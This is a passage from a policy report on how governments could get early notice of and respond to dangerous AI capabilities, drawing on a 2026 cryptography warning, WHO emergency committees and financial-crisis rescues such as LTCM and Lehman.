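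Intelligence agencies matter most for foreign laboratories, which have no reason to volunteer anything to Washington. According to Horizon, a national security memorandum that accompanied the June order made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for prioritising the collection and analysis of information on foreign AI. Rosen and Covino propose that the director's office also track rivals' computing infrastructure, training work and movements of skilled staff. They would tie these indicators to responses agreed beforehand, such as tighter export controls or more spending on automated defence. This would give only general early warning. A rival's chip count, for example, suggests that a strong model is coming but gives little idea of what it will be able to do.

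A government can also test a model after release, as CAISI did with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. The results are reliable because testers work with the released model itself. Testing cannot undo the release, but the government can still tell hospitals or banks what to defend against.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The best test so far of early notice from developers came in early December. On Wednesday 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which include classified and military networks, to adopt post-quantum cryptography immediately. These encryption and signature methods are designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and six other technology companies backed the call the same day. On Thursday the Financial Times reported that AI models had found the weaknesses behind the warning, and on Saturday Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed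 it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update to the same method can remove them. The newer post-quantum standards use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. The companies said they had reported the findings promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not identify the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

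Officials sent mixed signals about urgency. The NSA wanted an immediate change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said there was no immediate threat. These positions are compatible because replacing cryptography across a large organisation takes years, so a danger several years away can justify starting today. An adversary can also record encrypted traffic now and read it later. The NSA was addressing the most sensitive networks, while Whitehouse was talking to a newspaper. But no algorithm had been named, and a hospital network manager who read both statements would have had trouble deciding whether to drop other work.

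With advance notice, the NSA could issue its instructions before anyone had published an attack, and it could brief an ally. The labs used the time to restrict access to the findings, tighten security around their strongest models and begin adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

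It did not produce a finished defence. Even the two companies that knew most expect to need months for their own systems, and every other organisation started later with less information. It also did not make the discovery exclusive. The labs acknowledged that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and the fact that two teams reached similar results separately suggests fairly strongly that a third could. Secrecy was also imperfect, since the Financial Times had the story two days before the labs confirmed it.

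Notice still seems to be the part that went best. Outsiders cannot check whether the labs reported "promptly" while the dates remain secret, but there is no sign that either lab delayed. The labs told the government voluntarily, since no deadline in the table would have required it. A mathematical discovery in a laboratory harms no one and is not an incident. The delivery delay made up most of the total, so a faster report would have shortened the total only slightly.

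### A permanent centre for information

A developer might now report a problem to CAISI, the NSA, CISA, the Treasury (which leads the clearinghouse for software flaws), the Super Intelligence Force or, for some incidents, the state of California. Several researchers want a single permanent centre instead. Rosen and Covino propose making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a "federal fusion point" for AI risk. It would combine classified intelligence about threats with what CAISI learns from companies and outside testers, then warn the agencies and industries that need to defend themselves.

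Hersman argues for an AI threat fusion centre mainly by pointing to threats other than cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and companies and government already have ways to share unclassified information about them. Biological attacks are rare, and no comparable channel exists for them. A developer may know that its model is good at designing proteins but not that a hostile group wants that help. Intelligence agencies may know about the group but not the model. Neither can judge the danger alone, so Hersman wants them to build the centre's team before the next crisis.

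There is a strong argument for a standing body here, because trust and security clearances take months to arrange. The harder problem is whether developers would use it, given the fear that the June ban will keep executives quiet. Hersman describes trust between companies and government as low after an intervention that looked punitive and arbitrary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, describes the ban as an implicit threat to every later developer.

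A little arithmetic shows when that fear would bite. Suppose a developer cares only about money. Let *B* be the cost of a ban, *p* the chance that reporting leads to one, *q* the chance that the government finds out anyway and imposes the ban, and *F* the extra penalty for having kept silent. The developer does better by reporting when

p × B < q × (B + F)

If a ban would cost $100 million, reporting carries a 30 percent chance of one, and silence carries a 10 percent chance of discovery followed by a ban, the penalty for silence has to exceed $200 million before reporting is the less costly choice. These figures are invented, but California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small, and the October instruction specifies no penalty. To encourage reporting, a government can raise the penalty, get better at discovering capabilities itself, or make a ban less likely to follow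 an honest report.

Real companies have other reasons to report, including legal liability if people get hurt and employees who would object to a cover-up. The record since June is also more encouraging than pessimists expected. Anthropic reported the visa applications, and both labs reported the cryptographic weaknesses. In the Fable 5 case, silence would not have protected Anthropic, because the damaging report came from Amazon.

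But as far as outsiders can tell, none of those disclosures put a launch at risk. The cryptographic findings made the labs look responsible, and the visa applications were a minor embarrassment. Disclosure would be harder for a company that found a biological ability weeks before releasing a model on which it had spent billions. If that company kept quiet, the record would not show it, so a run of good disclosures is weaker evidence than it seems that companies will report what they find.

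A centre could make reporting a new capability less risky for developers if it had no power to ban anything and published rules for what happens after a report, starting with a joint test by government and company staff. It would still have to pass serious findings to officials who can act, so it could promise developers a fair process but not immunity. The current plan puts the reporting system under a Pentagon undersecretary, whose department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March.

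## Declaring an emergency: triggers and expert committees

Once a government knows about a dangerous capability, somebody has to decide whether it is an emergency, but during the Mythos affair nobody was responsible for that decision.

Health officials have made this kind of decision under written rules since 2007, when the current International Health Regulations came into force. More than 190 countries are parties to the regulations, which let WHO's Director-General declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The declaration is mostly a warning. It does not close borders, and governments can ignore the advice that comes with it.

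### From a local report to a declaration

The process starts in the country where the event is happening. Each country must keep an office, called a national focal point, that WHO can reach at any hour, and its health authorities must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours. Officials then answer four questions, as PAHO's *Risk assessment* explains (PAHO is the Pan American Health Organization, which serves as WHO's office for the Americas):

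- Could the event do serious harm to people's health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or a surprise?
- Is the disease likely enough to cross borders to be a real concern?
- Are other countries likely to respond by restricting travel or trade?

If any two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A country must report even a single case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, whatever the answers would be. For a case of cholera or Ebola, officials must work through the questions but do not necessarily have to notify WHO.

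Countries have reasons to keep outbreaks quiet, since the news can reduce tourism and exports. The regulations weaken this deterrent by keeping early reports fairly confidential. WHO generally may not share a notification with other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found evidence that the disease is beyond the country's ability to control. WHO can also act without a notification by asking a government to verify a report from another source, and the government has 24 hours to reply. China was answering such a request on 3 January 2020 when it responded to WHO about cases of unexplained pneumonia, according to *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a presentation by Dolea, the head of WHO's secretariat for the regulations.

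A Director-General who thinks an event is an emergency consults the government concerned. If the two agree, the Director-General can declare the emergency and ask an expert committee what countries should do about it. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. A government can therefore delay a declaration by about two days but cannot veto it.

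WHO's Director-General forms an emergency committee only when an event requires one, choosing members from a permanent roster of experts according to the skills needed, with some regard to geographical balance. The members should include at least one expert nominated by the affected country. The committee elects a chair and hears from the country's government, which can present its case but can't ask for a postponement. It then advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision. The first committee, on swine influenza, met by teleconference on 25 April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*.

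The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports or leaving borders open. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, for up to three months at a time. They may not continue past the second World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, after the declaration. But the Assembly has endorsed keeping them in place longer for both polio and COVID-19.

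### The record since 2009

By Dolea's count, WHO had convened committees for ten events and declared seven emergencies by mid-2023. It has since declared two more. The table leaves out a few of the smaller cases.

| Event | Committee first met | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Swine influenza | 25 April 2009 | Emergency from 25 April 2009 to 10 August 2010 |
| MERS, a coronavirus disease | July 2013 | No declaration |
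| Polio | 28 April 2014 | Declared 5 May 2014; still in force nine years later |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | Emergency from 8 August 2014 to 29 March 2016 |
| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | 17 October 2018 | Declared July 2019, after the committee had advised against it three times; ended 26 June 2020 |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | Emergency from 30 January 2020 to 5 May 2023 |
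| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | Emergency from 23 July 2022 to 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | Emergency from 14 August 2024 to 5 September 2025 |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 19 May 2026 | Declared 17 May 2026; continuing |

WHO was slow to act on Ebola in West Africa in 2014. Guinea confirmed its outbreak in March, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August, by which time the disease had reached three more countries and killed more than 900 people.

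With COVID-19 the delay was only a week, but a damaging one. The committee met on 22 January 2020 and split. It asked the Chinese authorities for more data, according to Villarreal (2022), and met again the next day because China had begun to seal off Wuhan. It then advised that there was not yet an emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the advice. On 30 January the committee changed its mind and he declared one. Jee, a committee member, explains in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that one purpose of the declaration was to alert countries with weak health systems so that they could prepare. Many richer countries did little until 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time.

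WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency without the committee's agreement, as Tedros did for mpox in 2022. The committee advised against a declaration in June and could not reach a consensus on 21 July, when nine members were against and six in favour. Tedros declared an emergency two days later. Regional bodies can also declare emergencies, and one closer to the outbreak may have a better view of it. When a new mpox variant spread in 2024, the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, declared a continental emergency on 13 August, one day before WHO.

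WHO declared no new emergency in 2025, and its next declaration, in May 2026, was the fastest so far. After four health workers died within four days in the DRC, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed on 15 May that the cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola strain, according to WHO Africa. Tedros declared an emergency on 17 May. The statement, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), listed only eight confirmed cases in the DRC, but also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths there, and two confirmed cases in Uganda with no apparent link between them. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than detected.

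Tedros declared the emergency before calling a committee, which he told reporters on 20 May no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The rules seem to have already allowed this, because both governments involved agreed that there was an emergency. A strict reader could object that a Director-General must also consider the committee's advice. Nobody had to settle the point, because the committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

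The declaration was quick and covered Uganda and the DRC from the same day, but what happened next depended on how each country could respond. The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone identified it, so in terms of the five delays, slow recognition had already cancelled out the time saved by quick authorisation. When the committee met again in August, Uganda had controlled its part of the outbreak and had found no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In the DRC, where armed conflict kept responders out of some areas, there had been 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Tedros extended the emergency the next day.

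### A higher level of alarm

Since September 2025 the International Health Regulations have had a level above the ordinary emergency, called the "pandemic emergency". The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) defines this as an emergency in which a communicable disease is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing each of these. The emergency must also need rapid, coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

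The Director-General must now consider this level in every emergency. Tedros did so for Ebola in May 2026 and decided the outbreak did not qualify. Countries could reject the change, and the United States did.

The new label adds little power under the regulations. The duties that follow from a declaration, such as WHO's duty to help countries get vaccines and equipment, also apply to ordinary emergencies. The label's main use is to give a legal meaning to "pandemic", the word governments reacted to in March 2020.

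### What critics say about the committees

The International Health Regulations define an emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. For *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks and recorded which of these three criteria each statement used to justify its advice, and in what words. The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently, and failed to explain which ones an event had met. In April 2019, for example, the committee on Ebola in the DRC saw no added benefit in a declaration, although benefit is not one of the criteria.

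In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein repeated the exercise with 101 statements (PHEIC stands for "public health emergency of international concern"). They found that committees have explained their decisions in more detail and with more structure since COVID-19, but that the criteria are still inconsistent. Both teams want WHO to publish a standard interpretation. Both also worked from published statements, which are summaries that several people have to approve, so the discussions may have been more careful than the statements suggest.

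The committees meet in private, and secrecy did damage in 2009. WHO withheld the names of the influenza committee's members until the emergency was over, saying this would protect them from outside pressure. Journalists then reported that some scientists who had advised WHO on pandemic influenza had done paid work for drug companies. An independent review found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but WHO could have answered the suspicion more easily if the names had been public.

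WHO now publishes members' names, checks for conflicts of interest before each meeting, and includes dissenting views in the report to the Director-General without saying who held them. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the Director-General must now also send countries the committee's composition and the evidence behind the recommendations. Closed meetings are still defensible, since some members work for governments and might not contradict their employers in public.

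The Director-General's own role is harder to fix, because the same person chooses the experts, asks for their advice and may overrule it. Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* quotes the legal scholar David Fidler on the "radical nature" of the power to declare. Whether the 2022 mpox decision looks good or bad depends on how one sees this arrangement. Tedros overrode a majority of his advisers, but he did so openly, so it was clear whom to blame if he was wrong. If the committee had held the power itself, its nine-to-six vote against declaring would have meant no declaration, and no one person would have been accountable for that decision.

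Many critics also dislike the lack of any alert level below a full emergency. In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level, and a later review committee proposed a "World Alert and Response Notice" for events that fall short of an emergency. According to Dolea, WHO replies that news of a committee meeting already works as an alert. That is true before the meeting, but a committee that meets and advises against a declaration can leave governments less concerned than if it had never met.

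The new pandemic level sits above the existing alarm, so it does not give critics the lower level they wanted. WHO does vary its advice within an emergency. In its recommendations of 22 May 2026 (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), WHO rated the risk "very high" for the DRC, "high" for Uganda and its neighbours, and "low" for everyone else, with different measures for each group.

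### Measured and judged triggers

Some triggers are numbers that anyone with the data can check, and others are questions that somebody has to answer. *Global Public Health Security* notes that the four notification questions take some judgement, which is why the regulations include worked examples. Countries need almost no judgement to apply the short list of diseases they must always report.

AI rules already include both measured triggers, such as the NSA's classified cyber benchmark and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and triggers that depend on judgement. The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June rested on officials' judgement of one report from Amazon.

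A measured trigger is quick, gives developers fair warning, and is hard to ignore, even for an official who would rather avoid a fight with a large company. But it catches only what it measures, and the NSA's benchmark measures only cyber skills. Scores also depend on how hard the testers try, because a model with better tools or more attempts can do things it failed to do the first time. Developers can aim for a score just below the line, a problem health officials don't have with viruses. A precise trigger can be late, as happened in 2020 with the World Bank's pandemic bonds, which paid out only after case counts met preset conditions.

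Expert judgement can deal with a danger that nobody thought to measure. But it is slower than a preset trigger and more vulnerable to pressure, and the committees' record shows that even conscientious experts can be inconsistent.

The health regulations sensibly combine fixed triggers with expert judgment. A country must notify WHO of any event on the fixed list, which takes little effort and is confidential, but no number of cases forces WHO to declare an emergency. An AI version could work the same way. A score above a set threshold would oblige the developer to notify the government and the government to convene experts, who would advise on any response that would disrupt the public or the company. Gomez and colleagues' proposal to treat three kinds of AI event like smallpox follows this approach, because it requires a report but leaves the response open.

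### How sure to be before acting

Experts rarely know for certain, early on, whether they are looking at an emergency. A simple calculation shows how sure they need to be. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, and *L* the loss that acting avoids if the emergency is real, after subtracting the cost of acting. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it is the better choice when

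p × L > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms in *p* to one side gives

p > C / (C + L)

If a false alarm causes 1 unit of harm and acting on a real emergency prevents 20, the threshold for declaring an emergency is a probability of 1/21, or about 5 percent. At a probability of 10 percent, the average harm is 2 units from waiting (0.1 × 20) and 0.9 from acting (0.9 × 1).

An official who follows this rule will be wrong most of the time, because acting on events that each have a 5 percent chance of being real produces about 19 false alarms for every true one. The policy would be right, but it would be hard to defend to a legislature after the tenth false alarm. Critics call hardly any of WHO's nine declarations in 17 years false alarms, apart from the one for the mild influenza of 2009, so either false alarms in public health do a lot of harm or WHO has been too cautious.

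Most disagreements about a particular case are about *L*, the loss that officials avoid by acting now instead of later. *L* depends on whether they can still act later. A government can shut down a hosted model next week, so waiting until then risks only the harm that attackers can do in a week. If that harm and the harm from a false alarm are each 1 unit, the threshold is 50 percent. On the day before an open-weight model is published, officials have no later opportunity to act, so *L* is the full 20 units.

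*L* can also be zero. If weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, as Anthropic argued, the June ban prevented nothing and was unjustified however likely the danger was. The committee that saw no added benefit in declaring an Ebola emergency in 2019 was also considering *L*, which was sensible even though the treaty's definition does not include it.

The threshold also differs for each thing a government might do. The figures below are invented, in the same units as before.

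| Action | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Loss avoided (L) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the experts together | 0.05 | 5 | 1% |
| Warn the operators of exposed systems | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |
| Delay a public release by two weeks | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Shut down a model already in wide use | 10 | 20 | 33% |

The best argument against a single all-or-nothing alarm is that a 10 percent chance of disaster is ample reason to delay a release but poor reason to shut down a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

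A benchmark result can justify some of the responses in the table but not others. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 new frontier models are real emergencies, and a test flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. It will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so a flagged model has an 18 in 116 chance of being dangerous, or about 16 percent. By the table, that is enough to delay a release but not to shut down a model already in use. A model that passes the test has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify a meeting.

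After several false alarms, people may stop listening, so the next alarm saves less, an effect that is easy to overlook. If only half the audience still responds, *L* falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold nearly doubles, to 9 percent. If a developer is punished over a false alarm, others may also become less willing to report.

The rule also suggests that each committee member should give a probability, which the Director-General could compare with a threshold. WHO's experts instead advise yes or no, so a split like the one over mpox looks like failure. In July 2022, six of the 15 experts favoured declaring an emergency. If the experts disagreed about the facts, that split would suggest a probability far above 5 percent. But they may have disagreed about what "extraordinary" means, in which case probabilities would not have helped.

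### What an AI committee could borrow, and what it couldn't

A government that wanted an emergency committee for AI could copy much of this. It could keep a roster of experts who already have security clearances, write down what counts as an emergency, and name the official who decides. Measures could lapse on a set date unless that official renewed them and gave reasons. A single body responsible for declaring emergencies might also have prevented the conflicting official notices about cryptography that network managers received in December 2026.

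The rule that the affected party may speak but not delay the decision seems especially useful. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no details of the concern in its letter of 12 June, so the company could not answer it. A two-hour video call with a few independent experts would have let Anthropic argue that weaker models could do the same thing, and need not have delayed the decision past that evening.

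The biggest difference is who holds the evidence. An outbreak leaves traces that its government does not control. Patients turn up in hospital, and Uganda found its two Ebola cases in its own capital. An unreleased model leaves no such traces, so unless the developer has given officials access, the committee would depend on the company that stands to lose most from a declaration, much as WHO's committee depended on Chinese data in January 2020. WHO's right to demand a reply within 24 hours is worth copying, but it applies to governments, so a legislature would have to impose a similar duty on companies. The problem shrinks after release because any customer can then test the model, as Amazon did.

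Timing is the other serious difference. The health regulations allow 48 hours to assess a report, 24 to notify WHO and 48 to consult the government, and the 2009 committee took up to another 48 to meet. That adds up to a week, which suits a disease that takes days to pass between people. But people can download an open-weight model within minutes of its release, and unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. For AI, the week would have to come before the release, so the trigger has to be a test result and the committee has to be able to consider a model the public doesn't know about. The committee could hardly publish its evidence until later.

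WHO can rely on non-binding advice because the governments receiving it have their own powers to quarantine and screen. An AI committee would often advise companies instead. Its advice might be enough to get banks to patch their systems, but stopping an unwilling developer requires a legal power that an expert committee would not have.

Disinterested experts would be harder to find for AI than for influenza. Many of the people who best understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, or own shares in those companies. The health committees offer a partial solution, since the Director-General can appoint technical advisers alongside the members. Engineers from the developer and its competitors could serve as advisers, explaining the model and then leaving before the members decide on their advice.

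## Bringing the decision-makers together: ad hoc groups and standing committees

A declaration of emergency changes little until the people who can act on it agree what to do. No single agency can carry out the whole response to a dangerous AI release. The developer can withdraw the model, a testing agency can measure its capabilities, software makers can patch the flaws the model finds, and banks or hospitals can disconnect exposed systems.

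When these people meet, they can combine their authority and settle in one meeting what would otherwise take a chain of requests between offices. They can also share private information that the others may need. Most importantly, several parties can commit at once when none of them would go first. The best-documented examples come from finance, where officials have repeatedly had only a weekend to do this.

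### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the rich. At the start of 1998 it had less than $5 billion of capital and had borrowed enough to hold about $125 billion of securities. After Russia defaulted on its domestic debt in August, investors around the world sold risky assets, and the fund lost 44 percent of its value that month.

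Each bank that traded with LTCM knew about its own contracts and had taken collateral against them, but none knew how much the fund had staked on the same bets elsewhere. On Sunday 20 September Peter Fisher, a senior official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, went to Greenwich with colleagues and a Treasury official, and the partners opened their books. Fisher could now see that a default would make all the lenders sell the same things in the same markets at once, which no bank could see on its own.

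On Tuesday morning he met executives from Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan over breakfast, and that evening about a dozen firms came to the New York Fed's building. Under the first plan, 16 firms would each contribute $250 million. The talks paused on Wednesday while the investor Warren Buffett, Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG offered to buy the fund, but their offer lapsed at lunchtime. Bear Stearns, which processed LTCM's trades, refused to join the collective rescue, so others paid more. By that evening 14 firms had agreed to put in $3.625 billion for 90 percent of the fund. Eleven of them paid $300 million each, Société Générale paid $125 million, and Paribas and Lehman Brothers paid $100 million each. The money arrived the following Monday.

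The Fed provided a place to meet, an invitation that bankers would find hard to decline, and a view of LTCM's whole portfolio. It contributed no money and had no authority over the fund.

The banks' own interest did the rest, though less easily than one might think. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of American regulators, reported in 1999 that LTCM had estimated its 17 largest trading partners would together lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it failed. That is an average of $176 million to $294 million each, which is less than the $300 million that most of the rescuers paid. Let *x* be a bank's payment, *r* the share of it the bank expects to get back, *ℓ* the loss the bank would suffer in a collapse, and *q* the chance that its refusal would sink the rescue. Paying makes sense when

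(1 − r) × x < q × ℓ

A bank that paid $300 million and expected to recover half of it would face a net cost of $150 million. If the collapse would cost it $176 million, it should pay only if there was at least an 85 percent chance that the deal depended on its contribution. If it expected to recover 90 percent, the net cost would fall to $30 million and a 17 percent chance would be enough. The arithmetic leaves out wider market damage, which gave the banks further reason to pay. A convener can make the banks more confident of getting their money back by opening the books, and can make each bank feel that it cannot safely stay out by presenting the rescue as all-or-nothing. The 14 firms recovered their money, and the fund closed early in 2000.

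Some critics think the Fed should not have intervened. In a 1999 paper for the Cato Institute, the economist Kevin Dowd argued that LTCM would probably have taken a private offer if its partners had not expected a rescue on easier terms. The partners said they could not legally accept Buffett's terms in the hour or so he allowed. Dowd's wider worry, that risk-takers would learn to expect such meetings, is harder to dismiss. It applies to AI developers too, because a company that expects the government to organise the clean-up has less reason to hold a model back.

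### The Lehman weekend, 2008

Ten years later the New York Fed tried the same thing for Lehman Brothers, then the fourth-largest American investment bank, which was in serious trouble over property loans. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, New York Fed president Timothy Geithner and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of Wall Street's largest firms. They split the bankers into separate teams to value Lehman's bad assets, work out how the industry could finance a sale, and prepare for a bankruptcy.

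By Sunday morning the group was close to a deal. Barclays, a British bank, was willing to buy Lehman without its worst assets, and the Wall Street firms had provisionally agreed to put up tens of billions of dollars to cover those. But under London's listing rules, Barclays needed a shareholder vote before it could guarantee Lehman's trading until the sale closed, and a vote would take weeks. The British regulator would not waive the requirement. British officials later said nobody had sent them a formal proposal, so people still argue over whether they vetoed the deal. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday.

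The most obvious difference from 1998 is the size of the rescue. LTCM needed under $4 billion from firms that had just had several good years. Lehman's would-be rescuers had to find roughly ten times as much while some of them were wondering whether they would be next, and Merrill Lynch spent part of the weekend arranging its own sale to Bank of America. Each firm's payment would have been far larger, the expected recovery was poor, and paying might not have saved the firm anyway.

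Government policy also complicated the talks. Paulson told the bankers there would be no public money, but some suspected he was bluffing, because the Fed had helped J.P. Morgan buy Bear Stearns six months earlier. Their suspicion was reasonable, since on 16 September, two days after the bankruptcy filing was being prepared, the Fed used its emergency lending power to rescue AIG.

Size and weakness might have ended the deal eventually, but it stopped on Sunday because the people who could say no were in London. In 1998, everyone whose consent the rescue needed was either in the building or in Greenwich. The response to an AI emergency could easily fail in the same way, for example if a foreign government hosts the computers that run the model, or if a company's lawyers find late on a Sunday that a customer contract forbids a shutdown.

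### The G20 leaders' meetings

The bankruptcy also led to the most ambitious improvised group of the period. Finance ministers and central bankers from the G20, a forum of large rich and developing economies, had met regularly since 1999, but the countries' leaders first met in that format on 14 November 2008, two months after Lehman failed. At a second summit in London on 2 April 2009, they announced $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy, which included tripling the International Monetary Fund's lending resources to $750 billion.

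At these summits, unlike in a bank rescue, each leader could commit a whole government. But the summits were slow by the standards of a weekend crisis, and by the Toronto summit of June 2010 the leaders were openly divided over whether to keep spending or cut deficits.

Chatham House sees the summits as evidence that crises mostly strengthen institutions that already exist. The leaders adopted the membership and practices of the finance ministers' group, sent most of the money through the IMF, and turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. Poorer countries outside the group had little say in the rules that followed, a common drawback of groups small enough to agree quickly.

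### Northern Rock and a standing committee that failed

Regular meetings were not enough for Britain to handle the Northern Rock crisis well. Since 1997 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the banking regulator, had shared responsibility for financial stability under a written agreement. Their officials met every month in a standing committee.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, raised most of its money from other financial institutions rather than from savers, and that funding dried up in August 2007. The FSA alerted the Bank and the Treasury on 14 August, so the three authorities had a month to act. They spent part of it hoping for a private buyer and disagreeing about how freely the Bank should lend, because its Governor, Mervyn King, feared that easy rescues would encourage recklessness.

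On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, before the authorities were ready to announce it. Savers queued outside branches the next morning, with good reason, because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. The queues lasted until the Chancellor, Alistair Darling, guaranteed the deposits on Monday 17 September. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

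The House of Commons Treasury Committee investigated the run. When a member asked King at a hearing who was in charge, he asked what the member meant by "in charge". In its report, *The run on the Rock* (January 2008), the committee put the main blame on Northern Rock's directors and found that the FSA had failed badly as a supervisor. It also criticised the three authorities for not preparing the rescue properly, and said a deposit guarantee should have been ready to announce along with the Bank of England's support.

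That exchange shows the weakness of an agreement that set out each authority's role but gave nobody the job of settling disagreements between them. The members shared information and met often, so of the five delays, notice, recognition and convening were short. Authorisation was slow, and the committee had no leader who could speed it up. The committee of MPs wanted a single senior official at the Bank with clear responsibility for failing banks. After the 2010 election a new government scrapped the three-way system and moved most of the FSA's work on the safety of banks into the Bank of England.

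The 1998 talks had no formal leader either, but the New York Fed chaired the meetings, and the bankers had only one decision to make before the fund ran out of cash. Northern Rock's authorities faced several connected decisions, each belonging to a different institution, and had just enough time to put them off.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a permanent committee that the Treasury Secretary chairs. It has ten voting members, including the heads of the Fed and the main financial regulators, and five non-voting members, and it must meet at least quarterly. Its strongest power is to place a nonbank financial company, such as a large insurer, under the Fed's supervision. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore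 veto it.

The council used this power four times, on AIG, Prudential, MetLife and the finance arm of General Electric. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge threw out its designation as arbitrary, partly because the council had ignored what it would cost the company. The council had removed the other three designations by October 2018. It still has the power, but for years no company has been subject to it.

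Critics disagree about whether the council is too strong or too weak. Insurers and many Republicans have called it secretive and unaccountable, and in 2012 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, urged it to keep better records of its closed meetings. Supporters of tighter regulation complain that it can only recommend action to its member agencies, which may refuse if they explain why. But its recommendations can still help break a deadlock. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lacked the votes to reform money market funds, which had suffered a run after Lehman failed. The council published its own proposals that November, and the SEC adopted reforms in 2014.

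The council has been less prominent in actual emergencies. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, the government decided by Sunday evening to protect all its depositors, under a 1991 law that requires the boards of two agencies and the Treasury Secretary to agree, after consulting the president. Similarly, when the Treasury and the Fed warned the bank chiefs about Mythos in April 2026, the council's chair and one of its members called them in, acting in their own names.

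This is not necessarily a failure, but it is a reason to spend little time and money on the committee. People who meet every quarter can phone each other on a Friday night without a formal session, and that may be a standing committee's main benefit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing the American government has to such a committee for AI, although it is meant to be temporary. President Trump announced it on social media on 4 October 2026. He named four leaders, who report to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott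 Bessent are also members.

It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day term that ends on 12 February 2027. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how the leaders divided the work.

| Part of the Force | Who leads it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief | Build the system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
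| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office | Protect essential services |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deal with wrongdoing, which the FTC or the Justice Department would prosecute |
| Accord working group | Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross | Carry out the White House's agreement with six AI companies |
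| Risk study | David Sacks, with the president's science advisers | Report on AI risks |

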